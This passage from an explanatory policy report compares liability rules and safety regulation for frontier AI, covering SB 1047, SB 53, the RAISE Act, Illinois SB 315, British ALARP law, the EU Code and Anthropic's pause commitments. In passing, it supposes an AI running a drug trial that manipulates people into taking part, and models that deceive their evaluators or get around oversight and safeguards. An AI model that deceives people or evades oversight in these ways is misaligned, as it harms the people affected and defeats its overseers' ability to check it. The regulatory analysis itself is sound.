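All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so the third followed *The T.J. Hooper* by making custom evidence and nothing more.

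The duty was hardly new. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* pointed out that the state's Civil Code already dealt with injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The bill mainly added enforcement by the Attorney General, who could sue over a violation that had not yet injured anyone but posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a violation caused harm or posed such a threat, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, that meant up to $10 million or $30 million.

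Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented it as modest, saying on his California State Senate web page that it required basic precautions, such as safety testing and cybersecurity, from a handful of extremely large developers. Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes part of the disagreement to possible misreadings of the text, which it says influenced the final amendments.

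Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He added, in a passage quoted by Michigan Public (2024), that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that he also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment.

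These objections concern the trigger, not reasonable care. If small models are just as dangerous, a legislature could extend the duty to them, and ordinary negligence law already covers models of every size. The point about high-risk environments has some force against the bill's fixed requirements, such as yearly audits, which would have applied to every covered model. It has less force against the duty of care, which would have required little of a developer whose model posed little risk. Wiener replied that the veto left powerful companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Negligence law still applied to those companies, but mostly only after they had injured someone.

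### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, similarly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The term "unreasonable" came from negligence law, but the state could have enforced the ban without a victim or proof that the model had caused damage.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading developers had promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. A good argument for the ban was that it would have made that kind of promise enforceable, using a measure the developers did not choose. The argument against it was that a developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model without fair notice of whether a court would call the remaining risk reasonable.

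Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The final law appears to have dropped the ban. SB 53 has no such ban, and Ramakrishnan describes both statutes as laws about safety frameworks, incident reports and the disclosure of precautions. If the ban is gone, a developer could comply with New York's act and still release a model whose risks a court would later call unreasonable. People harmed by the model would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

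### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence should be the main liability rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models that frontier AI systems run on. The main alternative is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

He argues in part that negligence law can cover more cases because it applies to conduct of any kind. Product liability law concerns goods that a company sells or distributes, so it would be hard to apply when thieves steal a model's weights, or when a model does damage while only the developer's own staff are using it.

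He also argues that strict liability would discourage useful services. Suppose a model's advice on drug doses is worth $100 million a year to patients, earns its developer $10 million and causes $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million a year and withdraw the service, although the benefits far exceed the harm. Under negligence law, the service would continue, but the people harmed would get no compensation.

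Supporters of strict liability respond that the government can subsidize useful services. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would take the money and still stop its model from answering risky questions. Only a subsidy for each useful kind of answer would change that, and no government is likely to manage one.

He admits that existing negligence law has gaps, and proposes two extensions to fill them:

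1. *A wider duty.* If a negligently built sales agent defrauds a customer, the law may give her no claim, because her loss is purely financial and a machine cannot commit fraud. Courts should require developers to take care not to release models that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
2. *A malfunction doctrine.* If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, its behavior alone is strong evidence that the developer was careless. Courts should let a jury find a breach on that evidence, without expert testimony about how the developer trained the model. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

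The first extension would cover more of the harms in this field, though still not the loss of public trust. The second suits flagrant failures but would help much less when a model gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis, or when a user tricks it into giving dangerous instructions, because the behavior alone does not show that anyone was careless.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), another law professor, Gabriel Weil, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American law classifies such activities as abnormally dangerous and makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution.

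His main complaint is that the negligence inquiry is too narrow. If he runs someone over in his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. He likewise expects courts to examine a developer's precautions but ignore its decision to build and release a system that nobody fully understands. Since nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, a developer could follow every best practice and still cause a disaster.

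Under strict liability, the court also doesn't have to define reasonable care. In the earlier example of a $50 million safeguard, no judge or jury would have to estimate how much it reduced the risk. The developer would make that estimate and bear the cost of getting it wrong. This is an advantage because the developer knows more about its model than anyone else, but only if it could pay the $100 billion.

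Ramakrishnan disputes the claim about narrowness. Courts have sometimes held that doing something at all was negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. A British judge said in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan thinks a jury is unlikely to forgive a developer that releases a dangerous model and argues that it had no way to make the model safer. He is probably right about flagrant cases. But he also says that judges may need to dismiss many claims early to protect useful services, and these might include some claims about the decision to release.

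Strict liability also requires hard definitions. If it covered only abnormally dangerous abilities, courts would have to decide which abilities those were. Attacking a power grid without human help would presumably qualify. Finding flaws in complicated software is a less clear case, because security teams do it every day to protect their own systems. Ramakrishnan argues that the only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh risks against benefits, which negligence law already does. Courts have also been reluctant to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them, so a legislature would probably have to act first.

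### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more than it has, and this weakens both rules. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last column of the table shows the cost of the measures plus the developer's expected loss under strict liability, which is the chance of catastrophe times $5 billion.

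| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The Hand formula requires the developer to take the comprehensive measures, because they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, a purely self-interested developer would ignore any damage above $5 billion and so choose the basic measures.

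Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better here than strict liability, since a careful developer can escape liability altogether. In this example, that is true only if courts require less care than the Hand formula does. If a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for them and owe nothing after a catastrophe, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic measures. But if the court would require the comprehensive measures, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would do better to choose the basic ones and risk bankruptcy.

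Weil's solution is to punish near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goals, and this behavior could have caused much worse harm. Weil would add punitive damages to cover the risk of the catastrophe that did not happen.

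As he acknowledges, this works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a harm 1,000 times larger than the most a company could pay or insure. The developer in the table, which has $5 billion, would need 40 near misses for each $200 billion catastrophe. For human extinction, at $10 million a life, even a company that could pay $1 trillion would need 80,000 near misses. Courts would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, the same probability that nobody had for the Hand formula.

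### Harms that appear after decades

Diseases caused by asbestos often emerge twenty to forty years after exposure. By 1982, lawsuits had driven Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, into bankruptcy. An AI developer's carelessness could take as long to hurt anyone, as in the earlier case where stolen weights lead to deaths forty years after the theft.

If a developer's conduct in 2026 came to trial in 2066, negligence law would require the court to decide what a reasonable developer would have done in 2026. Witnesses would have died, and the jury would have to disregard forty years of later knowledge about AI. Strict liability has a clear advantage here because the court would not need to reconstruct what counted as careful in 2026.

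The other obstacles are the same under both rules. The victim must show which model did the damage, but the developer has no record of how a copy on a criminal's computer was used. Weil concedes that liability works poorly when the chain of causation is long and complicated. Some states also bar claims over a product a fixed number of years after its sale, even if the harm has not yet appeared. A court may also reject outright the claims of people conceived after the mistake, as New York's did in *Enright*.

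A legal judgment decades away has little influence on a company today, even if it is certain to come. If managers discount future costs at 10% a year, a $1 billion payment due in thirty years counts as about $57 million now. If they also think there is a 50% chance that the company will have closed by then, it counts as less than $29 million.

Both professors accept that liability leaves some of the worst risks uncovered. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage a developer from testing its models, because the results may become evidence against it. He considers it urgent to regulate before harm occurs. Weil would turn to government approval of models as a backstop if near misses prove rare. Hyperdimensional suggests that collective insurance, like the scheme for American nuclear plants, may eventually be a solution for catastrophic risks. Such a fund could pay victims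 even after a developer had gone out of business. But a developer would have little reason to make its models safer unless its premiums rose with their danger.

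## Tolerable risk and reasonable practicability

In a negligence case, a court looks back at an injury and compares the defendant's conduct with that of a sensible person. Under a duty based on tolerable risk, an inspector or a court considers how large the remaining danger is and whether the company could reasonably reduce it further, so a company can break the duty without hurting anyone. British safety law has worked this way for half a century, and its regulator has published figures for how much risk is too much.

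### The British duty

Under section 2 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, every employer must ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends the duty to outsiders whose health or safety the business may put at risk. Most victims of an AI disaster would be outsiders. Section 3 has no exception for software, but a court might hold that a stranger's misuse of a model is not part of how the developer runs its business.

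The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum for poorly maintained cooling towers in which legionella bacteria could grow. It was enough that the bacteria might have escaped and put the public at risk.

Courts take the meaning of "reasonably practicable" from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case under an older mining statute. A mine roadway had collapsed and killed a man, and in its defence, the Board cited the cost of supporting every roadway. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine's owner had to weigh, before any accident, the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and could leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board had not shown that it was, so the man's widow won.

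The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also uses the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE considers that both phrases require the same tests, and notes that the courts have given little guidance on what ALARP means. No statute specifies how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1980s, HSE suggested that costs might have to be up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, and 2 to 10 times the benefits for risks to the public, depending on the level of risk.

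These factors make a large difference to the earlier example of a $50 million safeguard against a $100 billion catastrophe, where the Hand formula broke even at a 1 in 2,000 reduction in the probability of catastrophe. With a factor of 3, the developer must adopt the safeguard if the reduction is greater than 1 in 6,000, and with a factor of 10, if it is greater than 1 in 20,000. The Hand formula could not settle this case, but a factor of 10 requires the safeguard because even the experts' lowest estimate was 1 in 10,000.

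### Who has to prove it

The prosecution must prove that the employer exposed people to a risk, but under section 40 of the Act, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Putting this burden on the accused is unusual in criminal law, and in 1975 a member of parliament asked the government to move it to the prosecution. Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof* records that Harold Walker refused on the government's behalf, reasoning that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty. In 2002 the Court of Appeal held that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence.

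A similar clause would give a frontier developer a strong reason to record which precautions it rejected and why. It would also give the developer a reason to study safeguards before rejecting them, because it could hardly prove that the cost of a safeguard it had never studied was out of proportion to the benefit.

The European Commission, by contrast, challenged the British wording as too lenient. A European directive required employers to ensure safety in every aspect of work, and the Commission argued that "reasonably practicable" gave them an excuse the directive didn't allow. In June 2007 the EU's highest court dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for accidents regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British clause failed to meet the directive's requirements.

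### Limits with a duty underneath

HSE's figures come from the nuclear industry. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the Sizewell inquiry, recommended that the government explain its view of tolerable risk, and HSE published a first version in February 1988. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says the 1992 edition defined three regions of risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applied these regions to hazards of every kind.

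| Region | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The company must reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | The company must assess the risk properly, reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
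| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE usually asks for nothing more, but the company must still take any precaution that is reasonably practicable |

Most of the law's protection comes from the general duty rather than the upper limits. HSE reports that in 1999/2000 a worker's yearly risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 14,564 in mining and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Even the highest of these risks was about a thirteenth of the limit. If the limit had been the only legal requirement, farms could have let their death rate rise thirteenfold. The limit does, however, stop a company from arguing that a very dangerous activity may continue because making it safer would cost too much.

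Factors other than individual risk also matter. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government required providers of such activities to hold a licence, although past death rates were low. HSE explains that society expects very high standards from organisations that take charge of young people. HSE also suggested a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for the risk of a single accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 50 people, but doesn't specify a probability.

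The invented release decision shows why AI would need such separate limits. Line (A), a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, gives each of the world's eight billion people a yearly risk of death of 1 in 80 billion. Line (D) was a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of permanent loss of human control. If that killed everybody, and the whole chance fell within one year, each person's risk would be 1 in 1,000,000. That is on the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable region, so a limit on individual risk would put this chance of human extinction in the same class as a minor workplace hazard.

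Limits on accidents with many deaths rule out (A), but countries set them at different levels. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For transporting dangerous substances, British officials treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, which is the figure in (A). For tunnels and fixed installations, the Swiss environment office used 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

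### Enforcement and results

The duties carry criminal penalties, including unlimited fines, and since 2009 courts have been able to imprison individuals for most offences. Inspectors can also order a company to stop an activity that threatens serious injury. Elliott and Appleby report in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that more than 650 people a year died at work in Britain when the Act became law, and that the figure has since fallen below 200. They attribute much of the fall to the Act but accept that other trends may have contributed.

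How much credit it deserves is hard to say, because Britain also moved from heavy industry to office work. HSE's rates for 1999/2000 were about 47 deaths a year per million construction workers and about 3 per million service workers, so that shift alone would save many lives under any law. The accident count also leaves out diseases from past exposure to asbestos and other dusts, which still kill thousands of people a year. The record is encouraging for hazards that kill quickly and often enough to show up in the statistics, but it provides much less evidence about slow or rare ones.

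### Adequate protection at American nuclear plants

The United States has a general duty for nuclear plants too. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety without defining it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it through rules and licences. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. The Commission may consider cost when it orders improvements beyond that level. The American duty therefore sets a minimum that plants must meet regardless of cost, whereas the British test compares cost with risk everywhere below the upper limit.

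The Commission had already adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. One was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal came to roughly 1 in 2 million a year. A second goal applied the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer.

The regulator uses these goals to judge whether it should impose new requirements on plants in general, as Koessler and colleagues describe, and individual plants do not have to meet them. For AI, Koessler and colleagues also find it most promising to use numbers to guide the officials who write the rules, rather than as requirements for companies.

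### How the EU Code decides what is acceptable

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not say how much risk may remain. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still work from the 2025 text. Its chapter on safety and security sets out a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

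1. *Set acceptance criteria.* For each risk, the provider defines tiers, mainly by what a model is able to do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The provider has to explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable.
2. *Identify the risks.* Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, and harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
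3. *Work out how the harm could happen.* The provider writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model and gathers outside evidence.
4. *Estimate the risk.* The estimate may be a range of probabilities and losses in euros, or only a word such as "moderate".
5. *Apply the criteria with a safety margin.* The margin has to allow for abilities that the model gains after testing, abilities that the tests missed, and safeguards that users get around.
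6. *Decide.* The provider may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and then assess it again.

Suppose a provider has two tiers for biology. A tier 1 model saves a trained biologist some time, and a tier 2 model gets a novice through a step they would otherwise fail. A new model scores just below tier 2 in tests. If the provider applies a safety margin, it should probably treat the model as tier 2 already, because better software tools might raise it to tier 2 within months. Without a margin, the provider could release the model with ordinary safeguards.

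The provider writes its own criteria, whereas in American aviation the regulator decides how often a catastrophic failure may occur. The Commission can question a provider's criteria and fine companies that break the Act, but it has published no figure to compare the criteria with. Even when a risk is already acceptable, the British duty requires an employer to take a cheap precaution that would reduce it further. The Code requires only that safeguards make the risk acceptable, so a provider with generous tiers can stop reducing risk sooner.

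The Code allows criteria other than tiers for damage to public trust, line (C) in the invented release, because this is not one of the four compulsory risks. That is sensible, but it is unclear what the provider would write there.

### Proposals for explicit limits

A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be, while a capability threshold sets what a model may be able to do before its developer must add safeguards. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, three frontier developers had published capability thresholds, but none seemed to have set risk thresholds. Koessler and both colleagues also worked on *From Principles to Rules*, which helps explain why the two papers share a similar outlook.

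One proposal is to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company might first decide that no model should raise the yearly chance of a biological attack with 1,000 deaths by more than 1 in 100,000. It would then trace the steps from a model's answer to an attack and estimate how capable a model would have to be to exceed that limit. That estimate becomes the capability threshold, which testers can check much more reliably than they can check a probability.

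A company that states the limit first can use the same unit for cyberattacks and pathogens, and so avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. It also commits itself before it sees the results, when it has less reason to rationalize a convenient answer. But it may then be tempted to underestimate the risk. To guard against this, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step, such as the chance of acquiring a pathogen and the chance of releasing it.

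A limit also means little unless it specifies which hazards it covers, over what period, and against what baseline. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, about the same as the three combined. A limit on harm within twelve months would miss a weapon that takes three years to build. If each developer counts only the danger it adds beyond that from its competitors' expected models, all of them can behave recklessly and blame one another.

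Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company that crossed a threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, which could have a veto. This is prudent, but it gives up part of the benefit, because a company that may override its own limit can still find reasons to release a model unless someone outside the company holds the veto.

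In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. This is stricter than HSE's approach, which allows risks in its unacceptable region for exceptional reasons. Their eight risk categories include weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and economic disruption. A model crosses the threshold for biological and similar weapons if it is "substantially more useful" than existing sources for planning and carrying out an attack. It crosses the threshold for deception if it can substantially and persistently mislead its evaluators about its abilities or safety.

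One proposal is to set each capability limit well short of the level that could lead to disaster. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights, for example, might set the limit halfway to a human expert's ability, because it cannot take the model back. Some models would also be judged as if they had no safeguards, since users can often bypass or remove them.

Raman and colleagues also distinguish two ways to read an uncertain test result. Suppose the limit is a 10-point rise in novices' success at a laboratory task, and a trial finds a rise of 8 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 14. The model passes if the limit applies to the average, but fails if it applies to the top of the range. They recommend a larger trial here to narrow the range. A drafter who writes only "must not exceed 10 points" leaves whoever reads the results to choose between the two readings.

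Their thresholds are less precise than the name suggests. One template refers to misinformation whose reach grows by "x%", with the number left blank, and several others use the word "substantially". They define a substantial increase as one greater than a detectable increase, which is open to wide interpretation. They argue firmly that companies should not choose the numbers alone. In a survey they cite, between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set them.

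### What remains unsolved

By 2026 developers still relied mostly on capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the field and found that these thresholds capture whether a harm is possible but often neglect outside conditions, such as how many people want to cause it. Some developers treat a threshold as a signal to stop and others as a signal to add safeguards, and they often leave out the safety margin that the EU Code requires. Companies also tend to use their most advanced systems internally first, where outsiders know little about how the company makes decisions.

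Many developers now measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. They don't agree on the baseline, which may be a person without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's latest one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each release adds 10% to the previous level of risk, every increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was. Raman and colleagues also object to using other available models as the baseline, especially for a model whose weights anyone can download.

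The EU Code also requires a judgment about overall risk, but there is no settled method for making it. Engineers sometimes accept a higher risk in one place if they have reduced another by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that this transfers to AI, where the risks include deaths, financial loss and violations of rights. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For line (D) it surely should, because otherwise a developer could offset a chance of losing human control with better fraud protection for small firms.

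### Scarce data and permanent harm

Other industries also set limits too low to check by waiting for accidents. In American aviation, the limit for failures that prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight-hour, and a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers estimate such risks from the failure rates of parts, which fail often enough to count. For example, if a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, and the main pump and its backup each fail to respond once in 100 times, the accident should happen about once in 100,000 years.

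AI researchers are trying the same method. Ziosi and colleagues describe work that breaks an attack into steps, estimates each one and combines the results, including nine models of cyber risk. This could give ALARP a reasonable basis for (A), because testers can measure how much a model helps a novice with each step. But multiplying the estimates is less reliable here than it is for pumps, because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An attacker looks for the weakest safeguard, and a model that can deceive its evaluators might defeat several at once.

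Asquith's weighing of risk against sacrifice does not work for permanent loss of control. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If a precaution is required unless it costs more than ten times its benefit, a developer could refuse a $1 billion precaution only by proving that it cut the chance of disaster by less than 1 in 800 million. No test can detect a difference that small. A developer that carries the burden of proof must therefore keep buying precautions until it runs out of money or abandons the model, but it need not buy any if the regulator carries the burden.

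For such cases, the British framework also accepts that society may rule out some risks because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are. HSE says uncertainty can justify giving more weight to the consequences than to the odds. It tolerates a risk only if the risk is kept under review, so that a company can respond to new knowledge. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot usefully meet that condition, and nobody could correct a permanent loss of control after a review.

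"Reasonably practicable" still has some meaning here. Under that standard, a developer is wrong to omit an obvious precaution, such as limiting an agent's access to the outside world during tests, when the cost is trivial by any estimate. The standard can also support choosing a gradual, reversible release over an irreversible one. But it can't establish when a developer has done enough to prevent a disaster that has never happened. A legislature or regulator would have to set that threshold itself, by naming abilities that no company may release or conditions that a company must meet before release, and defend the choice as a political judgment.

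## Safety frameworks that developers write and must then follow

In SB 53, California's legislature named the catastrophes it wants to prevent but left each large developer to decide which abilities are too dangerous and which precautions to take. Each developer must publish those decisions and follow them. The major developers already had safety frameworks, and SB 53 added a penalty for breaking them.

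### What SB 53 requires

Only a large frontier developer, one with yearly revenues above $500 million, has to have a framework. Under the text in AGORA's copy, it must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The framework has to describe how the company:

- takes account of technical standards and the industry's best practices;
- sets thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
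- applies safeguards when its assessments call for them;
- reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company;
- brings in outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
- finds and responds to serious incidents;
- manages the risks of using its own models internally, including a model that gets around oversight;
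- organises itself so that staff carry all this out;
- decides when to update the framework.

SB 53 requires companies to describe their approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard for any of them. In the hypothetical release decision, the developer could publish a framework that accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, release the model, and still comply with the act.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Small developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much third parties were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three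 months. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act exempts these reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries.

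SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The ban also covers statements made outside the framework. If an executive told a newspaper that tests had found no danger, knowing that this was false, the company could be in breach even if it had fully followed its framework.

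Outsiders will seldom know what the tests found, so the act protects employees who do. A company may not stop or punish employees who warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made a report every month on its investigation, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. These protections cover only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

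The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. Smaller developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller one that hides an incident.

### The advantage of promising little

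Suppose one developer promises in its framework to test every model on 200 novices, and to hold back any model that raises their success at a laboratory task by more than 10 points. A second developer promises only "appropriate" testing. If both skip testing because they are in a hurry, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that no test was appropriate this time. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to make its promise as vague as the second's.

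Under California's act, a developer can be fined for departing from its framework but not for writing a careless one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* therefore overstates the act's reach in describing its treatment of catastrophic risk as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate.

Other law partly makes up for weak frameworks. SB 53 expressly leaves a developer's other legal duties in place, so a company that followed a weak framework could still lose a negligence case. The framework might even help the victim by showing which precautions the company had considered. But a victim can bring a negligence case only after being injured, and SB 53 was supposed to prevent such injuries.

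### What New York and Illinois changed

New York and Illinois copied California's basic design. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks and mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

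| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Regular filing to identify the company | No | Every two years | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the first two laws point by point. New York's amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. A large developer must tell the state who owns it, and may not operate a frontier model there without a current filing. The most important difference is that New York creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can issue rules and add reporting or publication requirements, so the state can demand more detail from developers without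 passing another statute.

Illinois went further with SB 315 by requiring the audit. California's SB 1047 had included outside audits, but the legislature left them out of SB 53. In February 2026, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted that they might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Illinois enacted its law five months later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call the audit a significant step beyond the other two laws (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

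The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act, sets out how the audit works. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

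This addresses one weakness of SB 53 by having an outside auditor check every year whether the developer did what it promised. It does much less about the other weakness, because an auditor who finds that a developer carried out the "appropriate" testing in its framework must report that it complied, even if the testing was poor. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

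### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer can also change its framework. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic adopted voluntarily in September 2023, before any of these laws. The policy sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

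| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The promise stays, but Anthropic may use interim measures instead of the required safeguards, and the longest gap between full tests grows from three months to six |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The security required at the third level no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
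| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic drops the general promise to pause |

Version 2.2 came about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model the company placed under the third level. The change may have been sensible, since a determined employee is much harder to stop than an ordinary criminal. But a company that relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it will struggle to convince outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

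Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, under version 3.0 of its safety framework, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued mainly that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. It also said that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve the strongest security alone. It replaced the promise to pause with a commitment to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

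One critic, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. ARI objects more broadly to letting companies that might benefit from weak oversight write the rules that bind them.

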